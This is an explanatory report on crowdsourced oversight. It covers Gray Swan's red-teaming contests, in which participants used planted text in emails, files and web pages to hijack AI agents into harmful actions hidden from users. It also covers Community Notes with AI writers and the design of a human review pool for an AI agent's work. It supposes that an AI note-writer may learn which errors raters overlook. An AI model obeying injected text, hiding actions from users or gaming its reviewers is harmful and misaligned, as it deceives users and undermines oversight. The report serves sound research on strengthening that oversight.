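Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, has run public contests since September 2024. Its website is also called Arena but has no connection with the site where visitors compare chatbots. The table covers three of the contests. The figures for the first, in autumn 2024, come from Gray Swan. Those for the spring 2025 contest, which the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored, come from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest, which tested whether hostile text in an email, file or web page could hijack an AI agent.

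| | Autumn 2024 | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize fund | $40,000 | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | 631 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 100,000 | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | – | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money per success | – | $2.77 | $4.63 |

In both of the 2025 contests in the table, the prize fund came to about $86 per participant. But only 161 people won anything in the spring contest, so more than nine in ten participants won nothing. The cost per success leaves out the staff who built the test environments and the computing the models used.

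The late-2025 contest became a series, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026. In October, Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

In late 2025, the top 50 participants made about 88% of the attempts and had about 88% of the successes. If mostly the same people led both counts, they made about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for everyone else, and succeeded at a similar rate per attempt. The top 50 therefore seem to have dominated mainly through persistence, although they may also have spent more of their attempts on the harder models.

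### Why people enter and who gets hired

Money is only a small part of why at least one regular contestant takes part. Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer at a games company, entered more than 1,000 of Gray Swan's challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. He told Forbes, in *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude*, that he started for fun, because he found it funny to see a model fail, and later came to think the work was important.

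Interest may not be enough to keep people taking part as the work gets harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company's online community has about 15,000 members, and he said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked hard to keep them engaged.

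A contest also gives organisers a work sample from people they would never have interviewed. The best performer on Gray Swan's original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. The top ten in the spring contest won fast-tracked job interviews with the company and the UK institute (Gray Swan, 2025, *UK AISI × Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*). By June, Gray Swan had hired more than ten contractors, several full-time staff and some interns from among its participants (Gray Swan, 2025, *Introducing the Gray Swan AI Proving Ground*). It now invites top performers to do paid testing.

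*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 red-teaming pilot with the US standards agency NIST that was open to any adult living in the United States. The pilot enrolled 457 people, and the organisers chose the testers for their next event from the 30 highest scorers.

Hiring testers from contests resembles promoting superforecasters, but there is less evidence about how the people chosen performed afterward. The Good Judgment Project kept scoring the people it promoted. Gray Swan's announcements give the number of hires but don't compare them with testers the company found in other ways. Since persistence explains much of a contestant's total, an employer who wants skill should also look at successes per attempt and at who broke the hardest models.

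### Successes that a program can check

Red-teaming is best suited to a contest when success can be checked objectively. In Gandalf, a public game described in *Gandalf the Red* (2025), players try to get a secret password out of a language model. Players who enter the correct password move up a level, so nobody has to judge whether their attack worked.

In 39 of Dziemian and colleagues' 41 agent scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, such as running a particular command. No program can check a rater's preference for one poem over another in this way.

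The rest of the scoring was less solid. In 34 scenarios, a language model also graded the agent's reply from 0 to 10, and an attack had to score above 7 on every criterion. The researchers took that threshold from earlier contests and did not test it on the new data. In the spring contest, players could appeal the automatic verdict to human experts at the UK institute.

A confirmed success also shows only that a model failed once. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many did not work. One success still disproves a claim that a model never does something.

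### Failures that contests miss

A contest can count one weakness many times. In the late-2025 data, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Dziemian and colleagues had removed only exact copies. Developers benefit from knowing that one attack works so widely, but fixing one weakness might stop all 63.

Contestants also have no reason to look for failures that don't score. In most of the late-2025 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those cases met the other criteria. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, about three quarters of the harmful actions didn't count as successes. Contestants were trying to avoid producing these unscored cases, though developers could still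 study the ones that occurred because they received the full data on their own models.

Slow or fiddly tests attract few people. At DEF CON in 2023, the challenge involving a hidden credit card number drew 2,350 conversations. A challenge that asked people to compare a model's answers about majority and minority groups drew 191, and one about inconsistencies between languages drew 414. The two challenges on demographic bias drew 773 and 720, even though bias was worth more points than a false claim. A contest with 50-minute sessions also can't find failures that appear only after weeks of use. An organiser can pay separately for dull work, as Gray Swan did in spring 2025 with prizes for finding harmless requests that models wrongly refused, but at some point hiring someone is simpler.

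Most importantly, contest results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users meet a failure, however many attacks succeed. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Dziemian and colleagues warn that these are not real-world rates. Their contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and real attackers seldom have this information. To estimate the rate for ordinary users, a developer has to sample ordinary conversations. If it checks 3,000 at random and finds no failures, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

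The organisers of DEF CON's 2024 contest paid bounties to contestants who showed that a model misbehaved more often than its published description implied. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the winner of the prize for best single submission recalls that the judges sent back a promising report because it had too few examples. They asked for 20 different prompts. The final version showed that the model readily invented legal information, and the developers added a warning to the model's description.

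That is more useful than one bad answer, but it takes longer to judge. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* had predicted longer reviews and a bigger backlog, especially for claims about bias. The judges also struggled with answers in Japanese and Korean, so from the second day they accepted only English, and failures in other languages no longer earned anything.

### First finds or rank

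Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest offered prizes for overall rank, number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a particular model in a particular way. The leaderboard counted how many different combinations of model and task each person had broken. Five people tied for first with 924, which is 21 models times 44 tasks, so they had probably broken everything that counted. Gray Swan separated them by speed, and the ranking could no longer show which of them was best at finding hard failures.

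Ranking by number of successes also over-rewards contestants for breaking easy targets. In the late-2025 contest, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A success against Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore much more informative than one against Qwen3 VL, but both count equally in the ranking.

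A prize for the first find corrects this, because nobody can win money on a target that someone has already broken. Contestants never broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scored scenarios, and first-find prizes would have steered them to those 24. But everyone else who works on the same target gets nothing. If 20 equally able people chase a $100 prize, each can expect to win $5 on average, and a beginner who expects to be slower may not bother. First-find prizes also encourage people to withhold promising ideas, and they don't reward anyone for confirming someone else's find.

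In spring 2025, the top ten contestants won about $53,700, only $10,000 of it for overall rank. The fourth-place contestant earned $9,262, more than the winner's $7,332. These totals combine prizes for first finds with prizes for speed and quantity, so they don't show which kind of prize produced the most useful failures. An organiser could test this by randomly splitting entrants into two contests with the same models, tasks and budget, paying one group for first finds and the other for rank, and counting the distinct weaknesses each group found.

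## Community Notes and journal referees

A program can often confirm that a red-teamer's attack worked, but no similar test settles whether a fact-check is fair or a scientific paper deserves publication. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), therefore relies on agreement among volunteers. Academic journals rely on referees, a few researchers who read each paper and advise the editor, usually without pay.

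### From a proposed note to a published one

A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to a source. At first only other volunteers can see the note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows it to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

An early version of the system, then called Birdwatch, published notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. A large enough political camp could get its own notes through that way. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that Twitter built to replace it. The model predicts how rater u will rate note n:

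predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is the rater's leniency. fᵤ and fₙ are the leanings of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when both lean the same way. iₙ is the part of the note's appeal that leanings and leniency don't explain. X publishes the note if iₙ is at least 0.40 and labels it "not helpful" if iₙ is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

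The model infers leanings from the ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right. It fits all its values by minimising the squared errors in the predicted ratings plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times heavier on μ, iᵤ and iₙ than on the leanings, so the model explains as much as it can by leaning before it attributes a note's ratings to broad appeal.

Suppose the model has placed eight raters at −1 and two at +1, all equally lenient, with μ at 0.2. Two notes each get eight "helpful" ratings out of ten. (The penalties would change the scores below by less than 0.02.)

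| | "Helpful" from the eight at −1 | "Helpful" from the two at +1 | Note's leaning fₙ | Note's score iₙ | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.30 | No |
| Note B | 6 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.68 | Yes |

A majority vote would treat these notes the same, but the model can distinguish them because it uses earlier ratings, which show that the eight tend to vote together.

The Community Notes model accounts for only one kind of disagreement, though. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X still places each rater on a single scale, which in practice runs from left to right. If two countries dispute a border, the left and right of one country could agree on a note that the other country rejects, and the model might count that as broad support. It also can't detect a mistake that both left and right believe.

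### How volunteers earn influence

New volunteers can rate notes but not write them. They start with a score of zero, which rises when their rating of a note matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. At five points they can start writing, as Twitter explained in 2022. Volunteers whose notes repeatedly end up as "not helpful" can temporarily lose the ability to write them.

In the system that Wojcik and colleagues describe, raters also had to earn their influence. The program ran the model once to give each note a provisional label, then dropped raters who had matched fewer than 66% of those labels. It counted only ratings made before a note had a label that raters could copy. It also dropped people who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half of the raters and ratings before the program ran the model again.

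Like forecasting crowds, Community Notes gives more weight to people with good records, but it measures those records by agreement with other raters. A newcomer therefore loses points for pointing out an error that most people will miss.

### Accurate notes that few people see

Medical professionals independently checked 205 Community Notes about COVID-19 and found 97% of them accurate, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). But vaccines have an expert literature that volunteers can cite, so the figure may not hold for notes on new rumours.

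Notes also seem to change minds. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, showed misleading posts to a random sample of users, some with a note and some without. People who saw a note chosen by the model were 26% less likely to agree with the post. In a separate experiment on the site, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the posts.

Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, found that only 8.3% of the notes written in the system's first four years reached "helpful" status, and 87.7% never got a verdict. A post of Donald Trump's police mugshot attracted 90 notes, and X published none of them. Helpful notes took an average of 26 hours to reach that status. A study they cite put the delay at 15 hours, by which time a post has usually reached 80% of its audience.

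The requirement for agreement probably blocks the most notes where people most need them. *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported that 93.1% of the false claims about the midterm elections that the company NewsGuard examined had no note. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, gives the example of a rumour that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed it, and people and AI systems both wrote notes, but none passed.

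An AI developer that acted only on complaints shared by reviewers who usually disagree with each other would respond to few false alarms but miss many faults. That trade-off may be acceptable for a public label on someone's post, but it is a bad fit for a safety review because one reviewer may be the only person to have noticed a real danger.

### Who keeps taking part

Community Notes had 1,408,000 contributors by June 2026, counting everyone who had written or rated a note. About 605,000 had been active in the previous month, but only about 40,000 people a month wrote notes. Since 2024, the top 1% of authors have written 36% of the helpful notes. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that Meta's version, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, also has more than 1.4 million contributors but only a little over 50,000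 notes.

Community Notes authors on X are leaving faster than they used to. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether the small chance of publication explains this by comparing first-time authors whose notes scored just above the publication threshold of 0.40 with those whose notes fell just short. Luck largely decides which of these notes are published, so a difference in how many authors came back would show the effect of publication. Mohammadi and colleagues cite the study for a 5% rise in retention, but in its current version Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues call any positive effect unclear. About 72% of the first-time authors wrote a second note, although most first notes are not published. Perhaps people who write notes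 want to correct someone and don't much mind whether anyone sees the correction.

### AI systems write and volunteers rate

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes while only people rated them. X adopted the idea in September of that year, and its volunteers now run what may be the largest unpaid review of AI-written text with a direct public effect.

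The largest AI writer belongs to X itself. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that it wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those published, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. It saved ratings by filtering out most of its drafts before volunteers saw them. Of about 240,000 drafts, about 40,000 reached the volunteers and about 3,600 appeared under posts. It also saves ratings by deleting notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after three.

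Whether AI or human notes rate higher depends on how researchers compare them. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. Volunteers approved 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But X showed AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes usually arrived later and got a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18 for human notes.

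R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of seven months of data, found a larger AI advantage across the whole site. Volunteers approved 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. They gave 304 ratings for each published AI note and 908 for each published human note. However, people and AI systems did not write about the same posts.

All three studies measure success by the volunteers' approval, which X also trained its writer to win. The writer may have learned to find better sources and use calmer language, or it may have learned which mistakes the volunteers overlook. Approval rates would rise either way. X could find out by planting a few notes with known errors, like the known-answer items on Quizz, and counting how many the volunteers approve.

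Control has also shifted toward X. DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that six accounts run by X wrote 55% of all notes published in September 2026. Volunteers can still reject any note, but they can't approve one that nobody proposed, and X now decides much of what they see. A company that filters its AI system's output before reviewers see it has the same power over its oversight pool. The company should show reviewers a random sample of what the filter removed.

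### Paying people to agree

Community Notes gives raters more influence when they match the verdict, and other organisers pay for matches. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 ways to reward honest answers that nobody can check. The simplest is output agreement, which rewards two people when their answers match. A computer game used it in 2004 to label pictures, pairing strangers at random so that they couldn't coordinate their answers. At best, the method produces common knowledge. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably won't know which kind it is.

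Peer prediction tries to fix this by rewarding an answer for how well it predicts other people's answers. Suppose raters call 20% of a chatbot's answers faulty. When one rater calls an answer faulty, a second rater does too 40% of the time, and when the first calls it fine, the second calls it faulty 15% of the time. The organiser therefore treats the first rater's "faulty" as a 40% forecast that the second will call the answer faulty, and "fine" as a 15% forecast that the second will call it faulty. The first rater's penalty is the Brier score of that forecast on the 0-to-1 scale.

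| | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| She sees a fault and reports it | 0.24 |
| She sees a fault and says "fine" | 0.30 |
| Average if everyone reads carefully and is honest | 0.15 |
| Average if everyone says "fine" without reading | 0.02 |

A rater who sees a fault does best to report it, even though she expects the second rater to disagree. Under output agreement she would do better to say "fine", which has a 60% chance of matching. But the last row shows the weakness of peer prediction. If all the raters say "fine" every time, they earn more than honest raters do, and none of them gains by being the first to tell the truth.

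In 2014, Gao, Mao and colleagues had participants play a peer-prediction game repeatedly online. Paying players by peer prediction made them less honest. They learned to coordinate on answers that carried no information, while most players who weren't paid this way told the truth.

Later versions pay only for agreement beyond what chance would produce, so a rater who always says "fine" earns nothing. Raters could still agree by relying on an easily spotted feature, for example by calling every long answer faulty. This can happen without coordination, since people who are short of time may all fall back on length. If every rater misses the same fault, all of these methods reward them for it.

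Lehmann concludes that the evidence for such methods is too sparse and weak to recommend their use yet. Most are also so complicated that participants can't see how they reward honesty, and an incentive can't work on people who don't understand it. The Bayesian Truth Serum did well in the crowdwork trial by Shaw, Horton and Chen, but that was one trial with small bonuses.

### Predicting what a good group will say

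In reciprocal scoring, the organiser splits people into two groups that can't talk to each other and rewards each group according to how close its median forecast comes to the other's. If people expect the other group to be well informed and honest, they can best match its forecast by giving their own best guess at the truth.

In an experiment that Lehmann describes, Karger and colleagues tested a variant in 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. They randomly assigned each person to one of three arrangements for ten forecasting tasks: no reward for accuracy, a reward based on the real outcome, or a reward for predicting the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. People rewarded for predicting the superforecasters' forecasts were significantly more accurate than those with no reward for accuracy.

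This is the most encouraging result for scoring without an answer key, but the experiment had two advantages that an AI developer may lack. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on events with known outcomes, and Karger's team also scored them against outcomes. Two groups of AI reviewers with no such record would have less reason to trust each other's judgement.

The method also discourages people from reporting rare discoveries. A reviewer might find a hidden flaw in a program and be 90% sure it is dangerous. If she thinks nobody in the other group will find it, she expects their median to be perhaps 10%, and her group does best if it also says 10%. She can't send them her evidence, because the method depends on keeping the groups apart. A false belief that both groups share causes the same problem, since even people who know better will expect the other group to repeat it.

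### Markets that settle on their own price

A self-resolving market is a prediction market that pays traders according to its own final price, because there is no event to wait for. In a 2023 design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, people give their forecasts one after another, and after each forecast the market closes with some fixed probability. When it closes, it scores nearly everyone against the last forecast. The last person has seen all the earlier forecasts, so their answer should contain the most information.

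Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium in this market, meaning that no trader gains by lying if all of them expect the others to be honest. The result is mathematical, not experimental, and we can infer little from it about what happens when traders expect something else. For example, if they all believe that the price will stay at 50%, each trader's best forecast is 50%, whatever they know.

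In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold, three quarters of their five-point push remained after a week, which suggests that someone could easily exploit a self-resolving market, one that settles on its own price. A trader who pushes a price from 50% to 55% pays about 52.5 on average for contracts worth up to 100. In an ordinary market with a fair opening price, she should expect to lose 2.5 on each. If the market settled on its own price after a week, at about 53.75, she would gain 1.25. Traders might watch more carefully if they knew the rule, but they would be watching each other's trades rather than evidence about the event.

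An organiser can avoid most of these problems by occasionally finding out the truth. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when there is only a chance that someone will check the answer. A journal could ask referees how likely each of ten studies is to replicate, then repeat one chosen at random and score the referees on it. Lehmann recommends scoring against the truth whenever it is available. For AI reviewers, thoroughly investigating a few random cases may therefore be more useful than a clever formula for comparing opinions on all of them.

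### Paying referees for speed

Journals can measure how long a referee takes, but they can't easily score the verdict. In 2014, Chetty, Saez and Sándor reported an experiment in which they randomly assigned about 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. The first had the usual six weeks to send in a report, and the second had four weeks. The third had four weeks and would receive $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth that it would publish referees' turnaround times.

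Referees given six weeks took a median of 48 days. The shorter deadline alone cut the median to 36 days, though missing it carried no penalty, and offering $100 as well cut it by about eight more. Publishing referees' turnaround times saved only two or three days, but it worked especially well on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and cash.

None of this had much effect on how many people agreed to review or on the quality of their reports. The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on speed, because the researchers had to rely on signs such as the length of a report and whether the editor followed its advice, and an editor can follow bad advice.

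After the journal ended the payments, referees who had been offered cash were no slower than those who had only ever had the four-week deadline. Many psychologists and economists have worried that paying volunteers makes them less willing to work once the money stops, and this is some of the best evidence in any of these cases that a modest payment needn't destroy goodwill. But the referees are professionals who know the editors and may want to publish in the journal themselves, while an anonymous rater has no such relationship to protect.

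More recent trials tested payment for the review itself. In a trial it reported in 2025, *Critical Care Medicine* offered $250 for some reviews and nothing for others. About 53% of the people offered money agreed to review, compared with 48% of the rest, but with roughly 700 invitations that gap could be chance. Paid reviews arrived about a day sooner and were no better or worse. *Biology Open* paid £220 a review and got much faster results, with first decisions within seven working days. However, its reviewers had signed up in advance and agreed to work quickly, which may have mattered more than the fee, and the journal didn't randomly assign papers to paid or unpaid review.

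Paying referees to be prompt is safer than paying them to agree with others, because they can't earn the money by guessing what someone else will say. They could still earn it by reading carelessly, so an AI developer that pays its reviewers to meet deadlines should check whether they start missing faults. Chetty and colleagues had no direct way to measure this.

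## A worked design for an AI review pool

The review pool in this section is invented. Suppose a company's AI agent finishes 10,000 pieces of work a month, such as bug fixes and data reports, and 100 of them (1%) have a serious fault. The company pays 500 part-time reviewers to look for the faults before customers find them, and its own specialists investigate whatever the reviewers flag.

| Design choice | Case behind it |
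|---|---|
| The company assigns jobs at random | OpenAssistant's volunteers crowded into the most popular task |
| Reviewers can open the agent's files and run its tests | Manifold's users forecast poorly when they knew little beyond a stranger's stated goal |
| Reviewers give a verdict before seeing anyone else's | Manifold's traders left most of a planted price change in place |
| Everyone who finishes the month's work gets a flat $200 | The Good Judgment Project paid flat fees, and Planet Hunters workers paid by time were the most precise |
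| Some jobs contain faults that the company has planted | Quizz used known answers to find out who knew the subject |
| The best reviewers can become specialists | Superforecasters kept their lead after promotion |

### What a flag is worth

Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 20% of sound work. With one reviewer per job, the pool catches 80 of the 100 faults but also flags 1,980 of the 9,900 sound jobs. Only 80 of its 2,060 flags, about 4%, are right, because sound jobs outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1. Specialists who investigate the flags will nearly always find nothing wrong, so they may stop taking flags seriously.

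Extra reviewers help if their mistakes are independent, but how much depends on how many of them must agree.

| Who must flag a job | Faults caught (of 100) | Sound jobs flagged (of 9,900) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |
| Any one of three | 99 | 4,831 | 2% |
| At least two of three | 90 | 1,030 | 8% |
| All three | 51 | 79 | 39% |
| At least three of five | 94 | 573 | 14% |

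The company chooses the two-out-of-three rule. It can get the same verdicts with fewer reviews by copying a cancer-screening service in the Australian state of Victoria. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes how two radiologists there read each mammogram, and a third reads it only if they disagree. Two of the pool's reviewers would disagree on 32% of jobs, so this method needs 23,200 reviews a month, or about 46 per reviewer, instead of 30,000.

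Shared errors shrink these gains. Suppose 10 of the 100 faults are invisible to everyone, and each reviewer catches 89% of the rest, so each still catches 80% overall. A majority of three then catches 87 faults instead of 90, a majority of five catches 89 instead of 94, and no number of reviewers can catch more than 90. If all the reviewers missed the same 20 faults, a second or third reviewer would find nothing new. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other usually missed it too.

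A majority rule can also overrule the only reviewer who is right. The pool misses about ten faults, and in about six of those, the first two reviewers disagreed and the third sided with the one who had missed the fault. So the company should let a single reviewer send a job straight to the specialists if they attach proof, such as a test that fails when anyone runs it.

### Why people miss rare faults

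Reviewers may catch fewer than the assumed 80% of faults when only one job in 100 has a fault. Psychologists have studied this by asking people to search for rare targets, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say they saw one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in willingness, so the pooled estimate may be too high, but the shifts were very consistent in direction.

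If reviewers become reluctant to flag work, the pool could miss many more faults even though their skill hasn't changed. In the standard statistical model of such decisions, a reviewer who becomes cautious enough to wrongly flag only 5% of sound work, instead of 20%, catches just 52% of faults. A majority of three such reviewers also catches 52%. The company could catch 89% by having three of them read every job and acting on any single flag, but it would first have to notice that they had become reluctant.

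Some faults will be much rarer than 1 in 100. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at spotting the rarest items. People who watch for rare targets also often get worse within the first 30 minutes, according to the research centre CASRA (2018), so the pool's reviewers should do only two or three ten-minute jobs at a sitting.

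People who check AI agents also miss faults that cause no visible failure, though finding a bug in a program is a different task from finding a weapon in an X-ray. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty work. Participants readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure, but they often missed silent ones and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. The company should therefore ask reviewers which tests they ran and give little weight to how sure they feel.

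### Planting faults

Threats are rare in airport luggage, so many airports insert images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of real bags. When a security officer presses the button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the planted images let officers see threats more often, give them feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, and show who needs more training.

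Laboratory results suggest that this improves detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68% to 76%, with no significant increase in false alarms. But when students searched for both a T and an O and every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one.

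An AI developer would therefore have to plant every kind of fault it worries about, and it can't plant one it hasn't thought of. The best faults to plant are those that specialists or customers have already confirmed in the agent's work. Planted faults must also look natural. Airport officers told Riz à Porta and colleagues that 34% of planted images looked unrealistic, for example because a gun lay where no attacker would hide it. If a planted bug is written in a different style from the rest of the program, reviewers may learn to spot the style.

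The company should tell reviewers the answer after each planted fault, but it shouldn't confirm every correct "sound" verdict. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards saying "nothing there" was larger in studies that gave feedback after every item, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there.

Chen and Howe's results are less favourable. They compared double reading with a system in which one person read each image and used the time saved for planted targets. Planting raised both detections and false alarms, and they found no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell targets from harmless shapes. They advised against a clinical trial. Their study is a good reason to keep the second reader, as this design does. The extra false alarms may also be acceptable here, since they take up some of a specialist's time, while a missed fault reaches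 a customer.

Suppose each reviewer gets 17 jobs with planted faults a month on top of 46 real ones. About 28% of the jobs the reviewer sees then have a fault, close to the 25% in Becker and colleagues' first experiment. But the company spends 27% of its reviewing budget on work it doesn't need checked.

### Measuring the reviewers

A reviewer who truly catches 80% of faults won't score exactly 80% on a short test. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/n), which is 8 percentage points with 25 planted faults and 4 points with 100. If reviewers' true catch rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the share of the differences in their scores that reflects real skill is

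5²/(5² + standard error²)

This share, which statisticians call reliability, is 0.28 with 25 planted faults and 0.61 with 100. Someone who scores 10 points above average is therefore likely to really be only 2.8 points better than average if the score is based on 25 faults, and 6.1 points better if it is based on 100. The 50 highest scorers will be about 4.7 points better than average if the company promotes them after 25 faults, and 6.9 points better if it waits for 100. At 17 planted faults a month, reaching 100 takes six months.

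These invented numbers are close to those of a real airport. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million responses by 728 officers to planted threats over four years.

| Reliability | Planted items needed in the invented pool | Planted items needed at the airport (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 149 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 256 | 214 |
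| 0.9 | 576 | 481 |

Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 good enough for a first indication but recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job. The pool's reviewers would need 15 months to reach 0.8, so the company can use six months of scores to offer extra training but not to dismiss anyone.

Officers' scores on the airport's planted threats also predicted how well they did in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items past them. An officer who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had almost 50% higher odds of catching the smuggler. But officers caught only 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than of the planted ones, so a reviewer's score on planted faults will probably overstate how many real faults they catch. The average score on planted threats also rose over the four years, until scores barely distinguished one officer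 from another. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

False alarms have to be measured on ordinary work, not on planted faults. Since 99% of real jobs are sound, if a reviewer flags 30% of them, nearly all of those flags are wrong.

Having specialists thoroughly investigate a random sample of cleared jobs would uncover far too few real faults to score and compare 500 reviewers. After a majority vote, only about one cleared job in 850 still has a fault, so investigating 100 a month would turn up one missed fault every eight or nine months.

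### Reviewers who hand the work to AI

These calculations assume that the reviewers review each job themselves. If three of them paste a job into the same chatbot, the company pays for three opinions but gets only one. The chatbot may also run on the same model as the agent, so it could miss the mistakes that the agent tends to make.

Estimates of how many online workers do this vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey with written answers in summer 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They found these signs in under 10% of responses on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They couldn't tell for certain who had used AI, but their methods are very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

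*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence for Prolific. The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to 712,930 submissions they had made by February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions. Most of the workers (68%) had used it at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases. The true figure could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see.

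The company should therefore be careful where it recruits, and look for a few heavy AI users instead of suspecting everyone. It can't rely on the people who pay for the work to notice AI use. Workers received payment for 99.6% of the submissions that ChatGPT had helped with, including all 60 where the instructions clearly banned AI. More than half of these submissions involved ratings, multiple-choice questions or other short answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't check.

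*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes a rating study that banned AI, blocked known browser agents, flagged anyone who copied text and put three attention checks in every 30 items. But Xu and Malkin point out that chatbots easily pass ordinary attention checks, and blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers. Planted faults have the same weakness as attention checks, since a good chatbot will find many of them. If it finds more than the reviewers do, the company should run it openly as a first check and pay people to look for what it misses.

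### Where volunteers aren't enough

Volunteers might do much of this work well if they found the agent interesting, but they are a poor choice when every job needs a reviewer. If only one recruit in six took part, as in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the company would need about 3,000 volunteers to get 500 who did even a little work. It also couldn't tell them which jobs to take, so dull jobs would wait longest, however serious their faults.

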